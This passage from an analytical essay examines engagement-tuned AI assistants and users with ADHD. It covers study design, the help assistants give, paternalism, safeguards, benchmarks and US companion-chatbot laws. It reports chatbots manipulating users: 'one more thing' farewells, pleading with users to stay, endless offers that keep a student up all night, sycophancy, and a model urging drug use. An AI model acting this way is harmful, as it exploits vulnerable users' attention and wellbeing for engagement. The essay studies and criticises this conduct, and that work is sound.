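T is 1 for people randomly assigned the engagement-tuned model and 0 for those assigned the same model without that tuning. The variable z is how many standard deviations a person's discounting is above average. The coefficient a is the average time spent on the untuned model, and b is the time that tuning adds for a person with average discounting. The coefficient c is how much more time steep discounters spend on the untuned model, and d is how much more time tuning adds for them than for average discounters.

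The claim that engagement tuning affects steep discounters more concerns only d, but a survey of people who choose their own chatbots can't separate d from c.

Estimating d takes many more people than estimating b. Suppose tuning adds 10 minutes of use a day on average and 15 for someone one standard deviation above average in discounting, and that daily use has a standard deviation of 50 minutes across people. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting the 5-minute difference. With 1,364 people, the number in the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues, there would be less than a 50% chance of detecting that difference.

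Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a larger effect. If tuning lengthens everyone's use by 20 percent, someone who already chats for an hour will chat for 12 more minutes, and someone who chats for half an hour will chat for 6 more. The heavier user's increase is larger in minutes but the same in proportion. Longer use is not in itself harm, so researchers would need to fit the same equation to sleep, missed deadlines and how people judge their use the next day.

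An AI company could run this experiment more easily than a university. It could give users the five-choice discounting test at the start of an A/B test, then a short survey about sleep and work a few weeks later.

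## What do these users gain from assistants, and could protection be paternalistic?

An experiment on engagement tuning would measure the extra minutes people spend chatting, but some of those minutes may be well spent. An assistant can take over several tasks that ADHD makes hard, at the moment a person needs the help. Estimates of harm and proposals to restrict use have to account for this benefit.

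### How an assistant can compensate for ADHD

An assignment like "write the report" is hard to start because it doesn't specify a first step. Zhu, Yu and Luo (2026), in *Scaffolding Metacognition with GenAI*, asked 20 university students with diagnosed ADHD to sketch the help they would want from generative AI, then showed the ideas to five ADHD coaches and intervention specialists. Some students got stuck before starting the work because their assignments were scattered across syllabuses, emails and group chats. They wanted an assistant that would gather everything into one list and help them split each assignment into steps small enough to begin. One student asked to see only a few steps at a time, since a long list can also be overwhelming.

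Six of the students found it hard to judge how long work would take. One imagined an assistant that would respond to a plan to spend two days on an abstract with "This is a two-hour task, not two days." A specialist suggested scheduling a full hour for a 30-minute job so that starting would feel less daunting to the student.

An assistant can also shorten the wait for a reward. A student who waits weeks for a grade on an essay can get an assistant's comments on a paragraph in seconds. According to an interview in BOLD's *Technology doesn't have to distract from learning*, students with ADHD need feedback during a task or immediately after it. In the model of present bias, making a task easier to start can benefit the most impatient people most.

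Many people with ADHD find it easier to work beside someone else, a practice they call body doubling. For *Two's a Crowd* (2026), Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 14 American software engineers with ADHD, eight formally diagnosed and six self-identified. Ten viewed AI tools positively, often as programming partners. One of them hesitated to ask colleagues for company because he did not want to bother them or have them watch him work. Another liked that an AI does not interrupt with small talk.

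### What people report and what researchers have measured

Most of the evidence about general assistants comes from users' own accounts. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Live Better with ADHD*, from the American ADHD organisation CHADD, describes benefits that adults reported in its peer support groups. In KSL's *People with ADHD are turning to AI apps to help with tasks*, a publicist with ADHD describes using AI to read and answer email, though she finds it misses the tone of her writing. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a user with ADHD who wrote that ChatGPT "gives me a way to put all my scattered thoughts in one place". The user admitted depending on it and defended the dependence as a relief.

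Assistants also create work that people with ADHD find especially hard. *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026) studied people with ADHD who learn from videos. Five participants used generative AI for help, but nine were hesitant, mostly because they doubted its accuracy. Checking the output is tedious, and one participant pointed out that people with ADHD struggle to sustain tedious work.

*Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether 2.0, an assistant that monitors which programs an engineer has open and for how long. It asks about a project, writes a checklist with time limits and remembers where the engineer left off. Experts who watched a recorded demonstration thought it could help people start, divide and resume work, as did one engineer with ADHD who used it. These opinions provide little evidence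 about whether the tool helps people finish more work.

In *You Are Not Alone*, Ara, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2025) compared what people felt with what they did. Twelve adults with ADHD laid bricks in virtual reality for 20 minutes in each of three conditions: alone, beside a human partner, and beside what they believed was an AI but was actually controlled by a researcher.

| Average result | Alone | Human partner | "AI" partner |
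|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bricks per minute | 8.49 | 10.82 | 11.06 |
| Agreement that they worked faster (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Bricks placed correctly | 86.6% | 90.8% | 88.5% |

Participants worked 27 to 30 percent faster with a partner, but their ratings of their own speed did not differ significantly. They also felt more accurate with a partner, though the measured difference was not significant. This suggests that people can overlook real help and can also believe they were helped when they weren't, although 12 participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The "AI" displayed scripted remarks and held no conversation, so the experiment is evidence that company helps but does not show whether chatting does.

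Clinical trials have tested narrower tools. *Chatbot-supported psychoeducation in adult attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder* (Selaskowski, Reiland and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 40 adults to either a chatbot or an ordinary app teaching the same material about ADHD. Unlike today's assistants, the chatbot worked mainly through fixed response options. Among the 34 who finished the three weeks, clinician-rated symptoms fell 21 percent with the chatbot and 24 percent with the app. The trial found no extra benefit from the chat format, and because it had no untreated group, it cannot show that either tool caused the improvement. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review, reports a more encouraging result from Jang and colleagues, in which adults with attention deficits became much less impulsive after four weeks with a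 therapy chatbot (d = 0.83).

A larger trial (D'Amelio, Betz and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of attexis, a digital intervention based on cognitive behavioral therapy*) gave 337 adults with ADHD their usual treatment, either alone or with a self-guided therapy programme. Those with the programme reported milder symptoms three months later. *Digital cognitive training improves quality of life for adults with ADHD* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial of a training app whose users tended to report a benefit but did no better on objective cognitive tests. None of these trials gave people a general assistant and measured how much work they finished, how many deadlines they met or how long they slept. Assistants plausibly help many people with ADHD, and users say they do, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

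### EFTeacher and the imagined future

A chatbot might also reduce discounting itself by guiding users through episodic future thinking, an exercise in which people vividly imagine specific events in their own future. Rung and Epstein (2020), in *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, tested the exercise in an experiment with 254 online workers. Those who did it discounted less steeply than two comparison groups, one of which thought about health information instead. *Imagining the Future* found that similar training reduced discounting both in people it classed as internet addicts and in people without problematic use. Neither study used a chatbot.

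Ahmadi, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking*, built EFTeacher, a chatbot based on GPT-4-Turbo, to lead people through the exercise:

1. It explains what makes a good cue, the short text that a person can later reread when facing a choice. The event should be something they look forward to, can picture clearly and could experience within one day.
2. It asks for an event about a month away, then for details such as the place, the company and the person's feelings.
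3. It turns the answers into three or four sentences in the present tense, and revises them until the person is satisfied.
4. It repeats this for longer delays, up to ten years, until the person has seven cues.

The evaluation tested EFTeacher in a single session with 25 adults with obesity, a condition researchers have linked to steep discounting. They gave the chatbot an average of 89.9 out of 100 for usability and mostly rated their cues 4 or 5 out of 5 for vividness, importance, excitement and how much they liked the event. Some said it had made them hopeful, while others found the questions repetitive. These results show that participants liked EFTeacher, but not that they discounted less afterwards or behaved differently. Its cues also describe events at least a month away, and a cue about nine o'clock the next morning might be more useful to someone chatting at midnight.

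### Can a company wrong someone who keeps saying yes?

Suppose a company learns from its tests that a closing offer keeps some people up later than they had planned, and retains the offer for that reason. Philosophers have given two reasons to think the company may wrong these people even though they typed "yes" every time.

One is manipulation, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making. Someone who accepts the offer without knowing why it is there has agreed to another reply but not to the influence. The definition fits some designs better than others. In De Freitas and colleagues' research, people who read the "one more thing" farewell recognised it as manipulative, so its influence was not entirely hidden.

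The other is exploitation, which does not require secrecy. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) treats it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that this can happen in a deal that both sides accept and gain from. A user could get a good outline, lose two hours' sleep, be better off overall and still have a complaint. But it is exploitation only if the company profits from the user's weakness, whether through advertising, renewals or better usage figures.

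Tuning can produce such behaviour without anyone planning it, which makes blame harder to assign. A company that never checked for the effect is more plausibly negligent than exploitative, unlike one that measured it and chose to keep it.

### Is preferring the present a mistake?

On the opposing view, steep discounting is not a defect. People who have often seen promised rewards fail to arrive have good reason to take what is available now. Even when rewards are certain, it is hard to prove that a person must care equally about every part of their life. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the usual theory of self-interest is hard to defend because it lets people favour themselves over others but forbids them to favour the present over the future.

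Preference reversals seem to offer a stronger case for protection, because people who plan to stop at eleven and then carry on go against their own plan. But the conflict does not show which preference deserves respect. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists for assuming that each person has an inner rational self with consistent preferences, and that psychology merely distorts its choices. Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to the same criticism, because it treats the forward-looking system's preferences as what the person really wants.

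This defence covers only the late nights of people who value another reply more than sleep. Someone who thinks it is half past eleven when it is one in the morning has not expressed a preference for staying up until one, and someone who is trying to stop and failing would rather stop. Both problems are common in ADHD, and respecting a person's preference for immediate rewards is no reason to ignore either.

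### Stigma and the loss of a useful aid

Protection aimed at people with ADHD can demean them. *Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies for Adults* (2026) cites a critical review in which Spiel and colleagues argue that researchers overwhelmingly depict people with ADHD as having deficits. They also argue that technology that tries to "discipline" these users into behaving more like everyone else is ineffective, stigmatising and harmful. *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024), which draws on the experience of neurodivergent people, notes similar complaints from neurodivergent researchers that designers treat ADHD users as "problems to solve". It does not reject medical approaches altogether, because only some people are in a position to ignore how hard these conditions can be.

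*Accessible Design in Integrated Development Environments* (2025) contrasts the medical model of disability, which tries to reduce the effects of a person's condition, with the social model, which looks for barriers in the environment. On the social model, an assistant that always proposes one more thing is a barrier. The objection about stigma therefore applies strongly to a restricted mode for people with ADHD, but hardly at all to making the assistant less insistent for everyone. A special mode would also require companies to know who has ADHD, and a system could use that information to target them.

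Restrictions could also take away help that people rely on. A nightly limit would cut off someone who has finally started a tax return as well as someone who is avoiding sleep. An aid may even be less effective when people are forced to use it. BOLD's interview describes a focus app that worked better for students who volunteered to use it than for students who had to, although the volunteers were probably more motivated to begin with.

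Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) offers a middle position, usually called soft paternalism. It allows others to interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If a user said earlier that they wanted to stop at midnight, asking them at midnight whether they still do easily passes this test. Locking out every adult with a diagnosis would not be justified on these grounds, because a diagnosis doesn't show whether a particular choice is voluntary.

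### Three hours on a plan

A student with ADHD might sit down at ten at night to write a report due at nine in the morning. The assistant splits the work into eight steps, and by 10:20 she has a usable plan. She accepts its offer of time estimates, and it goes on to offer a second structure to compare with the first, then a colour-coded schedule. By one o'clock the plan is excellent, but she hasn't written the report. She feels calmer than she has all week, gives the last answer a thumbs-up and goes to bed, meaning to write in the morning, but she misses the deadline.

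Suppose the report would take five hours to write without a plan, three hours with the plan she had at 10:20, and two hours and fifty minutes with the final plan.

| | Planning | Writing | Could finish at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | None | 5 h | 3:00 |
| Stops planning at 10:20 | 20 min | 3 h | 1:20 |
| Stops planning at 1:00 | 3 h | 2 h 50 min | 3:50 |

On these invented numbers, the first twenty minutes saved her two hours, and the next two hours and forty minutes saved her ten minutes. She is right that the assistant helped at the beginning of the session, but mistaken about the rest. The comparison also assumes that she would have started writing at ten without the assistant. If she would have avoided the report all evening, she may have lost nothing by using the assistant, and the plan may still be useful if her teacher accepts late work.

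The case is realistic. Understood's *6 ways AI can help you manage ADHD symptoms* tells readers that they can keep revising a plan with a chatbot "until it feels right", and some people could keep revising all night. One coach interviewed by Zhu and colleagues said that many people with ADHD spend too long on the first step of a task and leave too little time for the rest. Eleven of the 20 students described becoming so absorbed in something that they struggled to stop. Zhu and colleagues also warn that an agreeable assistant might endorse a student's wish to spend hours perfecting a creative project just before an exam.

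A human partner would probably have ended the session sooner. One engineer in Pimenova and colleagues' study said, "I don't feel like an AI gets bored", whereas a person eventually wants a break. Another compared working with AI agents to driving a very fast car without a view of the route, and said a human would ask why he was going that way.

The conversation alone does not show whether the company exploited the student. If the company kept the offers because they lengthened sessions, and profited from longer sessions, she would have a serious complaint even though she accepted each offer. If the same model without engagement tuning would have made the same offers, the fault would be poor judgement about when a plan is good enough. In either case, people who oppose paternalism can fairly say that she was free to stop, that calm has some value and that a forced cut-off at 10:20 would have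 been insulting. But they have no reason to defend the offers, because an assistant that said "This is enough to start on" would have left her just as free.

The dispute is hardest to settle when the same feature helps some users and delays others. An offer to work out the next step may help a student who is stuck but distract one who is ready to write. Removing it would protect some people but take away help from others, whether or not the company profited from it.

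### What the next morning can and cannot settle

The student's judgement the next day corrects the thumbs-up in one important way, because she now knows how the evening turned out. If she says she wanted to be writing by half past ten, this is good evidence that the later replies did not serve her. Hindsight similarly corrected the shoppers' ratings in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

But her verdict also depends on luck. If the teacher had extended the deadline by a day, she might have called the same evening productive, even though the assistant would have behaved the same way. She also can't know what she would have done without it. One of the coaches in Zhu and colleagues' study observed that many students with ADHD see themselves as fundamentally flawed. A student like that may conclude that she is bad at managing time and never consider the assistant's part.

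Her later self is not a neutral judge either. In the morning she faces the consequences and no longer feels the relief, so she may undervalue that relief, much as she undervalued the deadline the night before. Her regret also doesn't establish that the company wronged her, since people regret evenings spent with good books too. And someone who never realizes that a chatbot misled her may feel no regret at all.

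Her judgement carries more weight if it matches something she said beforehand. Suppose she told the assistant at ten o'clock, "Make me start writing at half past." If she still endorses that request the next day, the company can follow it without treating her as a patient or deciding whether preferring the present is irrational. An assistant that ignored the request and offered a colour-coded schedule would have failed by her own standard.

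## Which design safeguards could work, and for whom?

Users can set their own safeguards, for example by telling an assistant at 10:00 to make them start writing at 10:30. Developers can add others before release by changing the judgements they train a model on and the tests it must pass. Trials of such measures in chatbots are rare, so most of the evidence comes from phones and social media.

### Training on later judgements

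A thumbs-up arrives before the costs of a late night do. A company could ask for a second opinion later and train on that:

1. It picks a random sample of conversations.
2. A day or a week afterwards, it shows each user a short summary and asks whether the time was well spent.
3. It trains a reward model to predict this answer from the conversation alone.
4. It scores new replies with the prediction, and gives it more weight than immediate ratings.

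The third step removes most of the waiting, because a reward model trained on enough late answers can score a new reply immediately. The credit-assignment problem remains, since users judge a whole evening rather than each reply. Liang and colleagues improved a shopping chatbot by training it on hindsight, but the hindsight was simulated and each purchase had a clear right answer.

Many real users will ignore the question. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users regret their evening, and 10 percent of them answer, compared with 40 percent of the others. The company receives 370 answers, of which 10 express regret, so it measures a regret rate of about 3 percent instead of 10. Steep discounters may be especially unlikely to answer, because a survey takes effort now and any benefit comes later. Paying people to answer would help.

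Habit is harder to correct for. In a 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid some phone users for three weeks to spend less time on social media and other tempting apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than others while being paid, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. People's demand for an app therefore depends partly on how much they have used it recently. Someone who has chatted with a bot every night for six months may sincerely call it time well spent because an evening without it now feels empty.

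Allcott and colleagues suggest that people want to allow themselves more of an entertaining feature later, but want to restrict their later use of an addictive one. A company could therefore ask users at lunchtime whether they want the assistant to offer extra ideas late that night, and count a "no" against such offers in training. It could also filter harmful conversations out of the training data, but this worked only partly in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

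### Release tests that look past the average

Suppose 90 percent of users chat for 20 minutes a day and the other 10 percent chat for an hour. A new version shortens the first group's use by one minute and lengthens the second group's by 24. Most people now chat less and the heaviest users chat 40 percent more, but average use rises only from 24 minutes to 25.5, which looks like a mild general improvement in engagement. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the difference.

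The company has to define the groups before the test starts. If it sorts people by how much they chat during the test, the heavy group will include people whom the new version made heavy users, which biases the comparison. Heavy use is also a poor measure of susceptibility, because some heavy users are programmers at work. A better marker might be how often someone says goodnight and then keeps writing. To measure an effect among 2.5 percent of users as precisely as the average effect, a company needs about 40 times as many participants, which is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

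After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and let some users test models early and give feedback. These changes address the failure to listen to expert testers. OpenAI did not promise to report results for susceptible users separately.

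Outsiders have also built tests, such as *DarkBench* (2025), which checks language models for several manipulative patterns, including user retention, sycophancy and presenting themselves as human-like. In its retention questions, users seek friendship from the model, for example by describing an awful day and asking it to be a friend. These questions are better suited to testing companion chatbots than the assistant that keeps improving a student's plan.

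Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, created a broader test called HumaneBench. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that the test gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. The models answered with their normal settings, with an instruction to prioritize people's wellbeing, and with an instruction to disregard it.

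Under normal settings, the models behaved acceptably overall. According to ForkLog, 67 percent turned harmful when instructed to ignore human interests, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed prosocial. This matters most for apps that other companies build on these models, since those companies write the instructions. The more relevant result for ordinary users is that, even without a harmful instruction, models encouraged people to continue after hours of chat instead of suggesting a break. The scores date from November 2025, and the leading developers have since released newer models.

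A more recent test, ImpactBench, runs simulated conversations and has a judge score them. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, experts review the scenarios, conversations and verdicts, and the researchers repeat the judging to see how much scores vary by chance. Companies can use ImpactBench before releasing a model. Like the other two tests, it measures what a model writes, so finding out whether a chatbot's offer at midnight keeps people awake still requires an experiment with people.

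### Letting a conversation end

*The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 63 designs that prolong use and sorts them into four strategies. It does not cover chatbots, but each strategy has a counterpart in chat.

| Strategy | Counterpart in a chatbot | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Enticing, through curiosity or reward | Hinting at "one more thing" | Give the extra point in full or leave it out |
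| Pressuring, through obligation | Begging the user to stay | A plain goodbye |
| Lulling, by making it easy to carry on | Ending every answer with an offer that needs only a "yes" | Stop once the request is complete |
| Trapping, by obstructing the exit | Warning that deleting an account ends a loving relationship | A neutral exit page |

The plain goodbye has the best support, since people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment wrote almost nothing more after receiving one. Offers of more help are harder to limit because some users need them. A "next step" button could keep that help available without the chatbot offering it at the end of every answer.

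Shorter answers protect people only if they are complete. If an assistant halves its answers and the user has to ask twice as many questions, the user has more chances to get distracted. Developers should therefore measure the total time it takes to finish a request. Companies could also turn off unprompted messages by default but let people schedule their own, since a person with ADHD may want a reminder at nine to start their tax return.

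### Why a commitment can work when a reminder fails

A commitment device is a restriction that people place on their own later choices. It suits anyone whose preferences reverse as a temptation gets close. In the earlier example, another turn of chat brings pleasure worth 3 now and harm worth 5 tomorrow, and the person's β of 0.5 halves the weight they give to anything that comes later.

| When the person decides | Pleasure, as it feels then | Harm, as it feels then | Choice |
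|---|---|---|---|
| At noon, about midnight | 1.5 | 2.5 | Stop |
| At midnight, after a reminder | 3 | 2.5 | Continue |
| At midnight, if continuing requires a wait | 1.5 | 2.5 | Stop |

A reminder makes this person decide whether to stop just when they want to continue. A limit they set at noon still applies at midnight, whatever they want by then. The last row assumes that the wait is long enough for the next reply to count as a later reward. If it is, the person can still extend the session for a good reason, but they decide after the urge to continue has weakened.

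John explains in *When Commitment Fails* that people who foresee their own reversals should be willing to pay to remove the tempting option. Allcott and colleagues (2022) tested this on phones. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded what was on their screens every five seconds. A random 60 percent could also set daily time limits for each app, and any change took effect only the next day. An app closed when its time ran out. Some people could extend the limit immediately, some only after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some not at all.

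Access to the limits cut use of the six apps studied, which included Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Setting a limit was optional, but 78 percent of people set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the function for three more weeks, which suggests that they had trouble stopping on their own.

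The researchers then estimated how much use comes from self-control problems. In their model, a person planning ahead values x minutes of use at u(x), but when the time comes acts as if it were worth:

u(x) + γx

The extra term, γ, represents temptation. Use today also raises demand tomorrow, so temptation compounds through habit. The model predicts that without temptation, people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, a drop of 31 percent. This is more than double the effect of the limits, but it depends on how the model represents habit. Although habits had time to weaken over the 12 weeks, the measured effect of the limits shrank slightly, perhaps because motivation faded.

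The limits helped people more if they scored higher on a phone addiction questionnaire or wanted to cut down. The team did not report results by ADHD or discount rate. But its first survey included a practice exercise in which people chose between payments at different times, so the existing data might allow a rough test of whether people who discount future payments steeply benefited most.

Wanting a commitment is not always a sign of self-knowledge. Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts to visit the gym more and found, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, that mistaken beliefs and careless choices partly explained who accepted. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who wanted limits also showed other signs of self-control problems. They concede that they guided people in their surveys to set limits matching their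 ideal use, and that just offering the limit function would probably have achieved less.

### When limits backfire

Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin (2023) on the weaker kind of limit, a reminder that people can ignore. In most of them, people divided five or six minutes between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and dull typing for pay. Setting a reminder usually made no difference or increased the time they spent on the fun activity, even though this cost them money. People seemed to treat the limit as a budget they were free to spend. In one experiment, 51 percent believed the limit had reduced their time on the fun activity, and only 8 percent realised it had done the opposite.

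When the team had nearly 300 adults set a daily limit on TikTok, only the 29 percent who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. The most popular choice was an hour, which was more than most people had been spending. A chatbot that suggests a two-hour limit could therefore lengthen the sessions of someone who usually stops after an hour. Later research reported in the University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) similarly found that TikTok's own reminders and limits may lead some people to spend more time online.

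Limits that someone else chooses can fail because users don't keep to them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking Beyond the Limits of Screen Time* describes four studies in which researchers asked young adults to keep social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The vast majority regularly went over despite daily reminders, and their wellbeing did not improve.

### Trials that measured self-control or ADHD symptoms

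The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a field experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. An app recorded their social media use for two weeks and then intervened for four. One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app. Another had to say how long they planned to stay, and got a reminder if they stayed longer. A third had to reflect on their reasons and feelings every fifth time they opened an app.

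| | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily time | −31% | −36% |
| Change in number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Change in average session length | +27% | +40% |
| Extra time between last use at night and first use next morning | 16.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Reflection had little effect. Planning cut use by 36 percent among teenagers with low self-control and by 25 percent among those with high self-control. Waiting cut use by 30 to 40 percent at all levels of self-control, though the authority's report is inconsistent about whether teenagers with low or high self-control benefited slightly more. Satisfaction with social media stayed the same in every group.

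Every group received an intervention, so part of the drop could come from participants knowing that an app was monitoring them. The review *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology* describes an app programme with impulse-control exercises that reduced phone use, but use fell by a similar amount in the control condition. The small change in the reflection group, though, suggests that monitoring alone did not produce the Danish results.

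For chatbots, the rows on sessions may matter more than the totals. A wait before an app opens mostly stops people from opening it out of habit, and those who still opened it stayed longer. Someone who opens a chatbot once at 10 p.m. and uses it until 1 a.m. would be delayed by only six seconds. Asking users at the start how long the session should last fits that problem better, though they can still override the limit. When the Danish teenagers reached the time they had set, they stopped in 43.5 percent of cases and extended the session in the rest. Requiring a wait of a few minutes before any extension would make the limit more binding.

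In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use computers. In the group that blocked access first, daily phone time fell from 314 minutes to 161. Across both groups, sustained attention, measured with a computer task, improved by 0.23 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD.

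The researchers had expected ADHD symptoms to change the block's effect on attention, but found no sign of this. People with many symptoms therefore seem to benefit about as much as others, if they can tolerate the block. Only 25.5 percent of participants kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days, although 83 percent were motivated at the start to use their phones less. Those who dropped out had poorer sustained attention at the start than those who finished, so the people a strict block might help most may also be the most likely to abandon it. Neither this trial nor the Danish one recruited people with an ADHD diagnosis.

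### What companies offer

Several of the main companies' measures concern children or emotional attachment. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. In September 2025, Meta changed how it trains its chatbots to put more emphasis on teenagers' safety, according to ForkLog. Neither measure helps adults with ADHD.

Adults mostly get softer measures. In August 2025 OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions, though users can dismiss the reminder with a tap. If Silverman's results carry over, such a reminder will do little for people whose preferences reverse, but it may help those who have lost track of time. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about the user is. Android users can limit their time in any app with Google's Digital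 Wellbeing, and iPhone users can do the same with Apple's Screen Time, but Allcott and colleagues note that most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately.

Published results on safeguards measure what models write more than what users do. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update had cut answers that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how long people chat or when they go to bed. Cohen's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* quotes Karen Shen, who led the study of Reddit posts on compulsive chatbot use, as calling companies' recent guardrails a step in the right direction but "not enough". Her team suggests reminders that the chatbot is not human. These might help someone attached to a companion chatbot, but probably not someone who keeps asking factual questions and already knows the chatbot isn't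 human.

### Protecting everyone or only some users

Whether to protect everyone depends largely on how much a safeguard inconveniences the people who don't need it. Suppose 100 users in 1,000 are susceptible, and a safeguard saves each of them 20 unwanted minutes a night. A plain goodbye doesn't inconvenience the other 900 at all, while a nightly lockout is as bad for each of them as losing 5 minutes. The company can apply the safeguard to everyone, to users flagged by a classifier with 87 percent accuracy, or to those who choose it. If the safeguard is optional, suppose 60 percent of susceptible users choose it, and others do so only if it suits them.

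| Net minutes saved per night | Everyone | Flagged users | Users who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 2,000 | 1,740 | 1,200 |
| Nightly lockout | −2,500 | 1,155 | 1,200 |

On these invented numbers, everyone should get the plain goodbye, and the lockout should be voluntary. Using detection to assign the lockout works almost as well as letting users choose it, but it imposes the lockout on 117 misclassified people who don't need it. Detection also requires the company to infer something close to a diagnosis from private conversations and store it. A leak could expose that information, or later training could produce a model that exploits it. Keeping the inference on the user's device would reduce the risk of a leak more than the risk of exploitation.

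The case for letting users choose a safeguard depends on how many of them do. If only 5 percent of susceptible users found the setting, it would save 100 minutes, and detection would look far better. Allcott and colleagues report that people rarely use the limits already on their phones, partly because companies bury them in menus, but 89 percent used them when the surveys guided them through the process. The researchers therefore suggest regular prompts to set a limit, or default limits that people can change or turn off. A default would also reach people who don't foresee their own reversals and so would never ask for help, though Silverman's experiments suggest it shouldn't be set too high.

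A company can also respond to the situation without classifying the person. If a user says at 10 p.m. that they want to be in bed by midnight, the assistant can remind them at 11:55, save their work and tell them where to resume in the morning, all without knowing whether they have ADHD. A user who needs another hour to finish a tax return can say so in one sentence, without revealing anything about their health.

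## What does the law require, and whom does it protect?

A user who asks an assistant at 10 p.m. to stop them at midnight depends on the company's goodwill. California, Washington and Oregon have passed laws on companion chatbots, but their rules against prolonging use protect only minors. The European Union's AI Act can protect some adults with ADHD, but a regulator would first have to prove a lot.

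### The clause that California dropped

California nearly adopted a broader rule. A clause in state senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 243, would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent them from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which sets out the bill's versions, shows that the clause at first covered only minors and that legislators later extended it to all users. They removed it in the amendments of 4 September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act without it on 13 October.

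The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the argument for the clause in its July 2025 analysis, *SB 243*. It observed that some chatbots send messages such as "I miss you" when a user goes quiet. The committee thought this could deepen dependency in lonely people, and it read the clause as covering such messages. It also quoted the conversation in which Williams and colleagues' model urged a man to take methamphetamine.

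The Legislature's published analyses give no reason for dropping the clause. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), written for the final debate, lists several of the September changes, including fewer notices to adults, self-reporting in place of outside audits, and exemptions for smart speakers and video games, but it does not mention the dropped clause. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over four of the changes, but the loss of the clause was not among them. TechNet, a technology trade group, had led the opposition, but its printed objections concerned the definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of notices and audits, and private lawsuits. TechNet later wrote that legislators removed the audits after companies explained the burden. Legislators may have dropped the clause in the same negotiations, but this is a guess.

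Losing the part about unpredictable rewards may matter less, since experiments have not found that children with ADHD persist longer for such rewards. That part would also have been hard to apply to a language model, whose answers vary in quality whatever the operator does. The part about encouraging engagement mattered more because it could have covered the "one more thing" farewell and the closing offer, for adults as well as children. It was also broad enough to cover an offer to help someone who is stuck work out the next step.

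The act that Newsom signed requires operators to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Keeping an adult chatting does not by itself violate the act.

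### What Washington and Oregon bar

The governors of Washington and Oregon signed their states' laws in March 2026, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques". Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list, and both lists apply only to minors.

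| Practice | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or affirmations meant to prolong use | Only excessive praise | Yes, on any schedule |
| Showing distress when the user wants to leave | Yes | Yes |
| Prompting the user to return for companionship | Yes | Not listed |
| Discouraging breaks | Yes | Not listed |
| Simulating romance | Yes | Yes, in a separate rule |
| Encouraging isolation from family, or secrets from parents | Yes | Not listed |
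| Presenting purchases as necessary to the relationship | Yes | Not listed |
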